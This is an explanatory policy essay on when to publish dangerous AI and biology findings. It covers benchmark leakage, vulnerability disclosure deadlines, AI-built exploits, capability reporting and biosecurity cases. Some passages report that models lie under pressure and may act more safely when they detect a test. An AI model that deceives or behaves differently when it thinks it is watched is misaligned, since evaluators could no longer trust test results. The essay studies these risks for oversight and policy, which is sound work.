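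A developer can also adopt a published test and set a pass mark that is easy to meet. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) allowed the company to release a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. Grok 4, already on sale, had a dishonesty rate of 43% by xAI's later figures. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning a disaster caused by an AI with aims its developers did not intend. A later version of the framework, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), gives no numerical threshold in its section on which risks xAI will accept.

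Sometimes a model has seen the test questions in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same tests, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, and even copied a typo.

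When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE dropped from first place to last, and its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85 to 69. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway.

These tests measured capability, but the same thing could happen to any safety test whose questions and approved answers are online. The researchers could run their check because the developers had released the base models. A more secretive developer's models would be much harder to check.

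A model may also recognise a test it has never seen. Nayan and colleagues found that 24 of 37 open-weight models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, though even the best model did worse than people. Telling models that a grader would assess their response lowered the share of harmful requests they complied with from 18% to about 13%.

This suggests that models can look safer in tests than they are, but the evidence is mixed. Telling the models that the situation was real lowered the share further, to about 12%, so they may have become more cautious when the stakes seemed higher. The models were also fairly small. In xAI's audit of Grok 4.20, the model mentioned about 9% of the time that it might be in a test, and xAI acknowledged that the model could have noticed more often without saying so.

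Descriptions of a published test can end up in later models' training data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that models trained on such descriptions may act more safely without mentioning the test. It also cites a study in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on its answers. If the first result holds up, publishing a test could make it less valuable even if no developer deliberately trains models to pass it.

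### Descriptions of safeguards

A detailed account of a company's safeguards can help people defeat them by showing what the company watches for and what it might miss. Attackers benefit most from the particulars of the system in use. A rival developer needs to know the general design, what it costs and how well it worked, but it can largely do without those particulars because it has to adapt the design to its own products.

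Bucknall and colleagues make a similar distinction for protecting model weights. They think each organisation must keep its specific measures confidential, but that rivals could develop common standards and ways for outsiders to check them. Shared designs carry another risk, because one undiscovered flaw could expose every company that copied the same safeguard.

### Sorting methods, tests and safeguards

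Bucknall and colleagues also rated the risks of cooperating with a geopolitical rival in four areas of safety work. Verification means checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used in training. Protocols are agreed practices, including safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure includes shared software and computing power. Evaluations test what a model can do or how safely it behaves.

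| Area | Advances AI capabilities overall | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

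Bucknall and colleagues concluded that it is easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on evaluations and infrastructure. Protocols are easier because they mostly consist of what everyone already knows. Evaluations are riskier because testers need techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and those techniques can also improve the model in ordinary use. One such technique is asking a model to "think step by step", which some developers later built into the instructions for their reasoning models.

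The ratings are the researchers' judgements and leave out the benefits of cooperation. They also concern joint work, in which a rival might plant a hidden flaw in shared software. A rival cannot do this just by reading a paper, but publishing a paper makes it available to everyone else too. The table omits training methods such as RLHF, which a careless developer most needs to copy.

A method that mainly affects safety is generally worth publishing in full, because rivals need the details to use it. Training a model to reason about a refusal policy seems to be one such method. The decision is harder for a method that also makes models much more capable. Withholding it achieves little if rivals will soon discover it anyway, but could matter if they would otherwise take years.

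It makes sense for developers to publish a test's purpose, scoring method and usually its software, but withhold the questions used to judge a release. Tools that generate new scenarios, like the one xAI built on Petri, produce tests that are harder to memorise than a fixed list. Tests of weapons knowledge need more caution because the questions may be sensitive. A developer can publish a safeguard's general design and measured failure rate, but should keep its exact settings and any unfixed weaknesses private.

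## When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Keeping an unfixed weakness private gives someone time to repair it, but it also prevents the people at risk from protecting themselves. Publishing it informs them and their attackers at the same time. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out how to judge which side gains more. They were responding to the dispute over GPT-2, in which OpenAI and its critics had both borrowed arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe thought those arguments often held for software but doubted that they held for much of AI.

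### What each side gains

An attacker gains nothing from a publication if it can't use what it reads, or if it would have had the knowledge anyway, through its own research or from other attackers. The attackers who benefit most can apply a result but could not have discovered it, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A ready-made program that exploits a software flaw puts more attackers in this zone, because almost anybody can use it.

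Work meant for defence can help attackers too. The team behind Grover, a language model that writes fake news, also built a detector for its articles. When they used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect. A forger with free access to the detector could do the same.

Defenders likewise gain little from a warning about something they already know or can't act on. Beyond that, their gain depends on how many people start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists and how easily it spreads. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system in every affected building. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge is a more extreme case, because it doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against nuclear weapons.

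Researchers often argue that holding back a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe set this argument aside and want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should make. That seems a good way to set a norm, but it poorly predicts the effect of one company's choice. If other developers will publish the same result next month, a company that withholds it delays a secretive rival by a month at most.

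The framework mainly concerns deliberate misuse, whereas a secretive developer may be dangerous because it is careless. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that most of the same factors apply to careless users. The main difference is that somebody can fix the technology itself, preferably before publishing it.

### How software flaws become public

Software favours disclosure on most of these counts. There is a constant supply of flaws, so attackers are fairly likely to find them without help. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and can reach users through automatic updates. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the custom that Anthropic followed with the flaws Mythos found, generally has four steps:

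1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company or group that maintains the software.
2. The finder sets a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for serious flaws, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.
3. The vendor writes a patch and distributes it to users.
4. The finder publishes the details. Under Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, this happens on day 90 whether the vendor released a patch on day 47 or has not released one at all.

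The procedure relies on the threat of publication, because a vendor that misses the deadline leaves its customers exposed. Project Zero has made only five exceptions to its deadline in 12 years.

There is evidence that vendors patch software flaws faster once the flaws are public. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

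Publicity also attracts attackers. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) found that attacks on a flaw could increase as much as 100,000-fold after its disclosure. But it also examined 18 flaws that attackers had found first and exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure, so secrecy had protected the attackers in those cases. The two studies support the usual compromise of a private report followed by a firm deadline for publication, though both predate the use of AI by attackers or defenders.

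A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) warns that this may happen before users have installed the fix or even heard of the problem. A 2025 study cited in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) found that the median gap between a patch and the official disclosure in open-source software was 36 days. It also found that 23% of exploits appeared within a week and half within a month.

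### AI and the 90-day deadline

Working backwards from a patch to an attack used to take considerable skill. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) described an early sign of change, when a security researcher gave GPT-4 the patches for a flaw in a widely used networking library and asked it to write a working attack.

By November 2026, AI agents could do this on current phones. Google's Android system is built on Linux, and fixes to Linux take time to reach Android phones. *Aftershock* (2026) tested an agent on flaws that had been fixed in Linux but not yet on Android phones, and verified 17 working exploits. The researchers examined the Pixel 9 from its release in August 2024, and the Pixel 10 from its release a year later, until October 2026. At least one of the exploits worked on each phone at any time in that period, so an attacker with this tool could have kept continuous access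 to either model. The researchers regard 17 as a minimum because the agent failed on three flaws for which people had already published exploits.

Project Zero has shortened its deadlines in response. Since 2021 it had given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, and then users up to 30 more to install the patch, before it published the details. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team was dropping the extra 30 days. She argued that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details only creates "a false sense of secrecy". The 90-day deadline will shrink to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

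The other reason for the change is that researchers now find flaws faster. Project Zero finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year, and attackers have similar tools. When one team finds a flaw, it is therefore more likely that someone else has already found it, so each extra week of secrecy protects users less.

Vendors gave three reasons not to move to a 30-day deadline immediately. They would leave more flaws unfixed on publication day, they might neglect worse flaws that had no deadline, and some might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Silvanovich accepted that delay still has some short-term benefit, so the team is phasing in the change.

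Attackers were getting faster before AI could explain much of it. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates the average time between a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw. It was 63 days in 2018, according to Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative* (2026), and minus seven days in Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch existed. Attackers who strike before a patch exists can't have learned of the flaw from it. The negative average is therefore little evidence of how well AI reads patches, but it suggests that attackers often find flaws on their own, which is when disclosure does the least harm.

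Installing the fix is now often the slowest step. *CyberBinGym* (2026) cites research showing that even critical systems can go unpatched for months or years after a fix comes out. For their owners, software has become more like the master-key locks, in that a remedy exists but someone has to apply it to each system. Shorter deadlines will put these owners at more risk unless they can update faster or protect themselves in another way, such as switching off the vulnerable feature. AI can help here too, since defenders can use *Aftershock*'s methods to check that a patch works on their own devices.

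### Capability reports as early warning

A report that an AI model can find software flaws doesn't identify a flaw, so an attacker who has no access to such a model can do little with it. Defenders can do more with it, because if rivals follow the leading developer by a few months, the leader's report describes what a secretive developer may soon have, even if that developer never publishes anything. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, called for an urgent effort to use what they described as a narrow "defenders' window" (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*).

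The value of the warning depends on timing. Suppose a secretive rival would match the capability in six months without the report and in five with it. Six months is roughly the lag that AISI measured for open-weight models in cyber work, and the other figures here are invented. The last two columns show how many of the next 24 months the rival has the capability and defenders cannot counter it.

| Time needed for a defence | When defenders would start without the report | Exposed months without the report | Exposed months with it |
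|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | When the rival catches up | 2 | 0 |
| 12 months | When the rival catches up | 12 | 7 |
| 12 months | Immediately | 6 | 7 |
| No defence exists | – | 18 | 19 |

In the second case, the report lets the rival arrive one month earlier but lets defenders start six months earlier, which cuts the period of exposure by five months. In the third, defenders already knew about the danger, so the report helps only the rival. A report is worth publishing on these grounds if it saves defenders more time than it saves the rival, and if defenders can put that time to good use.

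The calculation is in months and does not measure damage. It also assumes that the report leaves out the techniques used to elicit the dangerous behaviour. A report that included them would help anyone with access to a similar model. A warning about the developer's own model is of no use to attackers before the model is released, but afterwards they can learn from it what to ask for.

### A browser flaw and a familiar voice

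Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends heavily on the remedy. For example, an AI developer might report that its model can find flaws in web browsers, or that it can imitate a particular person's voice. Criminals had already used voice imitation by 2019 to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone.

| | Flaw in a browser | Trust in a familiar voice |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it alone? | Quite likely, with AI tools | They already have |
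| Do defenders know about it? | Often not, until someone reports it | In general terms, yes |
| Is there a fix? | A change to the code, usually within weeks | Only partial ones |
| How does the fix spread? | Mostly by automatic update | Each organisation has to change its habits |

Publishing the details of the browser flaw after the patch is reasonable, because most users will soon be safe and the patch had already put the rest at risk. Artificial voices are harder to defend against, because people rely on recognising each other by voice and don't want to stop. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that software to detect artificial voices might require companies to monitor calls, would use a lot of computing power and would sometimes flag real people. A company can make staff ring back on a known number before they send money, but it has to train all of them, and the training doesn't protect other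 companies.

Such weaknesses matter even to organisations with up-to-date software. *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), Positive Technologies' summary of Mandiant's findings, lists software flaws as the most common way into a victim's network, at 32%. Voice phishing, in which a caller using a real or artificial voice persuades an employee to give access, came second.

A developer with a better voice imitator could help defenders by publishing how often it fools people, which might persuade companies to adopt call-back rules. Publishing the model or its training method would add almost nothing to the defence. Shevlane and Dafoe expected many AI dangers to be social in this way, and tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. Their conclusion still seems right for impersonation and fraud, but too pessimistic for the hacking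 abilities that dominate the debate in 2026, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws.

### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

A developer can also warn defenders before it warns the public. O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a procedure for this, modelled loosely on the one for software flaws. Dual-use capabilities are those that can serve both protection and harm. After interviewing 66 experts, they proposed three roles:

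- **Finders** discover that a model has such a capability. They include developers, outside evaluators, independent researchers and government testers.
- **A coordinator**, ideally a US government office, receives the reports, sorts them by urgency and passes them on.
- **Defenders** act on them. They include government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and firms in the threatened industry.

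O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the office would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. They also wanted Congress to make reporting compulsory for the most advanced developers and to protect employees who report on their own.

Companies had several reasons to keep quiet in 2024. They feared leaks of trade secrets, and they might have faced prosecution if a model worked out classified nuclear information. They also had no obvious office to report to. A researcher who can't find a trustworthy place to send a report may post it online, where attackers will see it.

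The scheme can work only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get hold of a model that has it. A public announcement tells them about the capability, so the scheme then works only while they can't get such a model. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a developer finds that its unreleased model can attack critical infrastructure. The government and the developer use the model to find and patch the weaknesses, and when a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect. A year now looks optimistic, because OpenAI soon matched an early version of Mythos and volunteers could patch the flaws that Mythos found only slowly.

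A capability also differs from a software flaw in that nobody can patch it out of every model in the world. Defenders have to strengthen whatever it threatens instead, and a coordinator can't be sure when they have finished. O'Brien and colleagues noted that AI capabilities lack reporting deadlines, but this uncertainty would make a publication deadline harder to set than Project Zero's 90-day deadline for software flaws.

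### What the United States has built since

The US government has adopted parts of this design, mostly for cyber security. In *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), President Donald Trump told the Treasury to work with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearing house for software vulnerabilities. The order also calls for a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets them. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

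The White House announced the clearing house, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026 and said it was already collecting and ranking vulnerabilities. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* (2026) noted that the clearing house was not open to the public and that it was unclear how it would work. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, although the project could help organisations decide what to patch first.

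Gold Eagle handles flaws in software. O'Brien and colleagues wanted an office that would handle reports about what AI models can do, and the closest equivalent is the order's separate, voluntary arrangement for testing models. That arrangement has several gaps:

- It covers only hacking. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, found no established way for companies and the government to share information about biological risks.
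- It doesn't clearly cover models that a company intends to use only internally, or give outside evaluators a role, as Rosen and O’Brien point out in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*.
- The National Security Agency decides which models count as dangerous under a standard it controls. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch its errors, and that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

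Companies may also have become more wary of telling the government what their models can do. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision and said a narrow way round the safeguards had prompted it. The company restored access on 30 June, after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman says the two sides were making up the rules as they went along, and that trust between them is now low. A company in that position has reason to report less, which is the problem O'Brien and colleagues hoped legal protection would solve.

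Even with a perfect reporting system, defenders would still have to do most of the work. Rosen and O'Brien's colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warn that hospitals and other organisations with small security teams won't become safer just by getting access to a powerful model. They need tools that fit their systems, and people to install them. Secretive developers can also stay out of a voluntary system, so the government has to infer what they may soon have from what other developers report.

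## What biology's disputes over publishing dangerous results show

A software company can usually fix a reported flaw within weeks. Biologists who find a way to make a virus more dangerous often can't wait for a similarly quick fix before publishing, because a new drug or vaccine can take years. Biologists have therefore argued since 2001 about whether to publish such results in full, in part or not at all. They call this kind of research "dual-use".

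Bostrom distinguishes several information hazards, including the idea that something can be done, the data needed to do it, and the attention drawn to a possibility that is already known. An editor can cut data from a paper but cannot make people forget an idea they have already heard. Bostrom warned that a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may convince an adversary that it is valuable.

### Mousepox and the 1918 influenza virus

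In 2001 Australian researchers published a study in which a mousepox virus they had modified killed even vaccinated mice. They had been looking for a way to control mouse populations, but a weapons programme might have tried something similar with smallpox, a related virus.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts the argument that followed. The Australian government considered publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Critics replied that information about manipulating smallpox could only endanger people. Other scientists at the same institution said the result had been predictable and nobody should have attempted the work. If the result was predictable, secrecy would have kept little from a competent weapons programme, though it might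 have kept the idea from people less able to think of it.

Some experts thought the paper had helped defenders, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and encouraged work on drugs against smallpox. No known attack has used the result. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold live smallpox virus, so would-be attackers' lack of access to the virus has probably protected people at least as much as their lack of knowledge.

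In 2004 the United States set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which can advise the government but cannot stop a journal from publishing. Its first case came a year later, when government scientists rebuilt the influenza virus that had killed at least 50 million people in 1918. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) reports that the board quickly supported publication, with little public debate. Supporters argued that understanding why the virus was so deadly would help researchers recognise and treat the next dangerous strain.

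The virus's published genome was a lasting data hazard. Few people could have used it in 2005, but nobody can withdraw it, and making a virus from its sequence has become easier since. Lewis and colleagues therefore advise scientists to consider what a release will make possible later as well as now. A developer that releases an AI model's weights has the same problem, because hardware gets cheaper and other people find better ways to use the model.

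### Transmissible bird flu

H5N1 bird flu rarely spreads between people, but it killed 454 of the 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections between 2003 and early 2018. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals influenza researchers most often use as stand-ins for people. The US government had funded both teams. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta that September. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

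The journals *Science* and *Nature* asked the NSABB for advice on the two papers they had received. In December the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board thought the likely benefits for treatments, vaccines and the monitoring of wild birds did not justify the risk that somebody would use the work to make a weapon. It worried less about accidents in laboratories that repeated the experiments. The journals could print the findings without the details needed to replicate them, and scientists with a legitimate need would get those details privately. The US health department agreed. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request "unprecedented in the annals of scientific research".

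The plan collapsed within four months:

1. In January 2012, about 40 influenza researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year.
2. In February, a World Health Organization meeting, made up mostly of influenza specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. It saw no practical way to give the details to some researchers quickly while keeping them from everyone else.
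3. In late March, the NSABB examined revised versions and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's.
4. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, and granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The majority now thought the details would not immediately help anyone do harm and could help countries watch for dangerous strains. Fouchier had also explained that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than the first reports suggested. One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had designed the March meeting to favour publication.

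By the time the board first voted, redaction could protect only the data, because Fouchier's talk had already revealed that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. The dispute spread that news far beyond his field. Lewis and colleagues point out that malicious people can also learn from such public disputes which approaches experts fear most.

The dispute prompted the US government to adopt an oversight policy for such experiments in March 2012. But the argument soon moved largely from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) observed in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*. Critics who feared an accident cared less about what journals published than about whether anyone did the experiment.

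### A withheld toxin and a rebuilt virus

In 2013 two papers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal accepted this because no treatment existed. The decision also denied the sequence to most of the people who might have developed one. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, they found that the toxin was less novel than the papers had suggested and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. Secrecy had made the mistake harder to correct, and an AI developer that announces a dangerous ability but shares none of its evidence could likewise cause alarm for longer than necessary.

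The horsepox dispute had the opposite problem, because the decision fell to whoever was most willing to publish. In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper describing how a Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, from purchased DNA. Horsepox is not a serious danger to people, and the team hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the paper would make it easier to rebuild smallpox itself. Two other journals had rejected the paper, but *PLOS ONE*'s committee on dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. The team's leader, David Evans, had told a World Health Organization committee about the work in 2016, so rejecting the paper could have withheld only the details.

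Rejecting a dangerous paper achieves little if another journal publishes it. Suppose ten editors each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous paper is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that a single well-meaning scientist can likewise release a hazard that nobody can take back. It adds that every citation of hazardous details makes them easier to find, even if they are already public. AI developers are in the same position as the editors, because a secretive developer can read whatever its most open competitor publishes, however careful the others are.

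### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about the risks of mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet create. Such bacteria would consist of molecules that are mirror images of those in ordinary organisms. They might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might spread with few natural enemies. The scientists also released a technical report of about 300 pages and recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed that it was safe. Several of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves.

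Publishing the warning risked drawing malicious readers' attention to mirror life, which few people outside the field had heard of. But the scientists thought making a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would take a large effort. In the meantime, a malicious reader could do little with the warning, while funders still had time to decide what not to support.

The warning about mirror bacteria also gave rivals less reason to hurry than Anthropic's announcement of Mythos did. Anthropic had already built the model it was warning about, so its rivals learned that they might be behind. Nobody had built a mirror bacterium, and some of the people issuing the warning were giving up their own research. An AI developer can sometimes give the same kind of warning by describing a danger it expects before it has built a system that poses that danger. But such a warning is harder to prove,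 and governments may find it easier to ignore.

### What attention did for al-Qaeda and Japan

The best-known evidence of an attention hazard is a memorandum dated 15 April 1999 by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. The journalist Alan Cullison found it on a computer he bought in Kabul in 2001 and published extracts in *The Atlantic* in 2004. Al-Zawahiri told a colleague, of chemical and biological weapons, that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make. American officials had been expressing that concern; in 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax an attacker would need.

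Al-Qaeda started its biological project with a few thousand dollars. It recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and later a Malaysian with laboratory training, who worked near Kandahar until the American invasion ended the project in late 2001. A US commission on intelligence concluded in 2005 that the work had gone further than analysts had believed. Experts still disagree about whether al-Qaeda ever obtained a dangerous strain, but it never used a biological weapon. The warnings seem to have motivated the group without giving it the skills, and they had made the task sound easier than it was.

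Lewis and colleagues write that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda's programme. This claim relies heavily on one man's explanation, in a document meant to win a colleague's support. Al-Qaeda wanted to kill large numbers of people, and might have become interested in biological weapons anyway.

Drawing attention to biological weapons had far worse consequences when a state with scientists and money took notice. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of these weapons in war. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan inferred from this public rejection that Western powers thought the weapons were useful, and was inspired to develop them and use them in the Second World War. Similarly, a warning about AI would be of little use to a small group that cannot train or run a powerful model, but it could lead a government with plenty of chips to start a programme.

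### The Soviet programme after 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks, kept only defensive research and turned over part of its main laboratory site, Fort Detrick in Maryland, to cancer research. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a treaty that banned the weapons but included no routine inspections.

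The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its own programme in secret, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

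The American renunciation of biological weapons did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop developing them. It probably did not create the Soviet danger either, because Soviet work on these weapons dated from the 1920s. It ended the risk of accidents and theft in the American offensive programme and helped make the Biological Weapons Convention possible. The convention gave other governments grounds to demand an end to the Soviet programme once they knew about it.

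Historians disagree about why Soviet leaders carried on, but part of the reason may be that they thought the United States was cheating too. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed this until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991, 22 years after Nixon's announcement. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former US diplomat, has argued that American intelligence encouraged the belief by passing false reports of a secret programme to Moscow, which would have undermined the United States' own openness.

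Other accounts give more weight to politics inside the Soviet Union. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped persuade the leadership to support weapons work based on modern genetics, a field in which Soviet science lagged. Western scientists were publishing their advances openly, so the secret programme could copy their methods, and its supporters could point to the Soviet lag to argue for more money. Russia still keeps the main military archives closed, so nobody can say with much confidence how much each cause mattered.

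An AI company that announces it has abandoned a dangerous line of research may not change a secretive rival's plans, because the rival can suspect that the work continues in secret. Alibek changed his mind after seeing the buildings for himself, but most AI companies do not let their rivals inspect anything.

### Data withheld from biological models

Publication disputes in biology now involve AI directly, because models can learn from the data that scientists publish. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, and Evo 2, which works with genomes, left some virus data out of training. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that the omission noticeably lowered ESM3's scores on tests involving viruses. Evo 2 did poorly on tasks about viruses that infect people.

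The omission was easy to undo. Some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses, and it became better at predicting other such sequences. Withholding data from a model therefore provides limited protection if the model's weights and the missing data are both public.

For this reason Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the most dangerous new data before AI developers can get it. They propose five levels of control. The lowest would cover the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. The highest would cover data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. Approved scientists could analyse the most sensitive data inside a secure computer system, which would release only checked results. Officials would lift the restrictions on a pathogen during a serious outbreak, when fast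 sharing saves lives.

The levels rest on Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption that models will need laboratory measurements of what viruses do. This may change, and they acknowledge that some models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If future models can learn enough from public sequences, controls on the measurements will achieve much less. More than 100 researchers have nevertheless called for safeguards on high-risk biological data, as Iraola Iribarren (2026) reported. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a paper in *Science*, likewise recommends narrow restrictions that governments would regularly reassess.

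### Vetted access to the DNA-screening results

In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft published a study in *Science* that handled all three hazards better than the H5N1 papers had. Companies that sell synthetic DNA use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. The team found that AI design tools could rewrite proteins of concern so that the software missed them. The team worked only on computers and did not make the proteins.

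Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team handled the discovery using methods borrowed from computer security, working confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. Together they developed software patches, and the team published only after companies around the world had adopted them. According to the *Science* paper, the patched software still missed about 3% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work.

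The team consulted government agencies and outside experts about what to publish. Some wanted full openness so that others could reproduce and extend the work, and others wanted restraint. The team settled on a public paper combined with controlled access to the sensitive material:

- Researchers apply to IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, and give their identity, their employer and their reason for wanting access.
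- A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.
- The material falls into several levels, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.
- Successful applicants sign an agreement, which includes confidentiality terms, before they receive anything.

Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running. Under the rules, IBBIS can release material once it is no longer dangerous, and can pass its role to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft believes no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such a system before.

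The NSABB had asked for something similar in December 2011 but had no working system for it, and the plan failed. Microsoft's team built the system first. It also had advantages that Fouchier and Kawaoka lacked, since DNA companies could patch their software and the team had not already announced its result at a conference.

The paper revealed that AI could defeat the older screening software, but by then the idea was less useful to an attacker because many companies had installed the patches. The arrangement gives less protection against a capable state, which could repeat the study with its own experts. Later work suggests another way to limit the hazard. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues used harmless stand-ins to test whether the redesigned proteins would work. AI developers could sometimes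 do the same, for example by testing a model's hacking skills on a simulated network instead of a copy of a real company's.

### What US policy now restricts

Current US policy mostly governs which experiments the government will fund. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. The ban covers creating mirror organisms and re-creating extinct pathogens, so the government would no longer fund the 1918 influenza reconstruction that its own scientists carried out.

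A new independent body must review research that might produce one of these results. A scientist who unexpectedly gets such a result must stop and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

The policy has few provisions on publication. It lists an information hazard among the harms that reviewers should consider, and a project's safety plan may require researchers to tell publishers about a sensitive result before submitting a paper. However, it only suggests that journals consider stricter review for such papers. This fits an American tradition dating back at least to 1985, when President Ronald Reagan directed that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted as far as possible.

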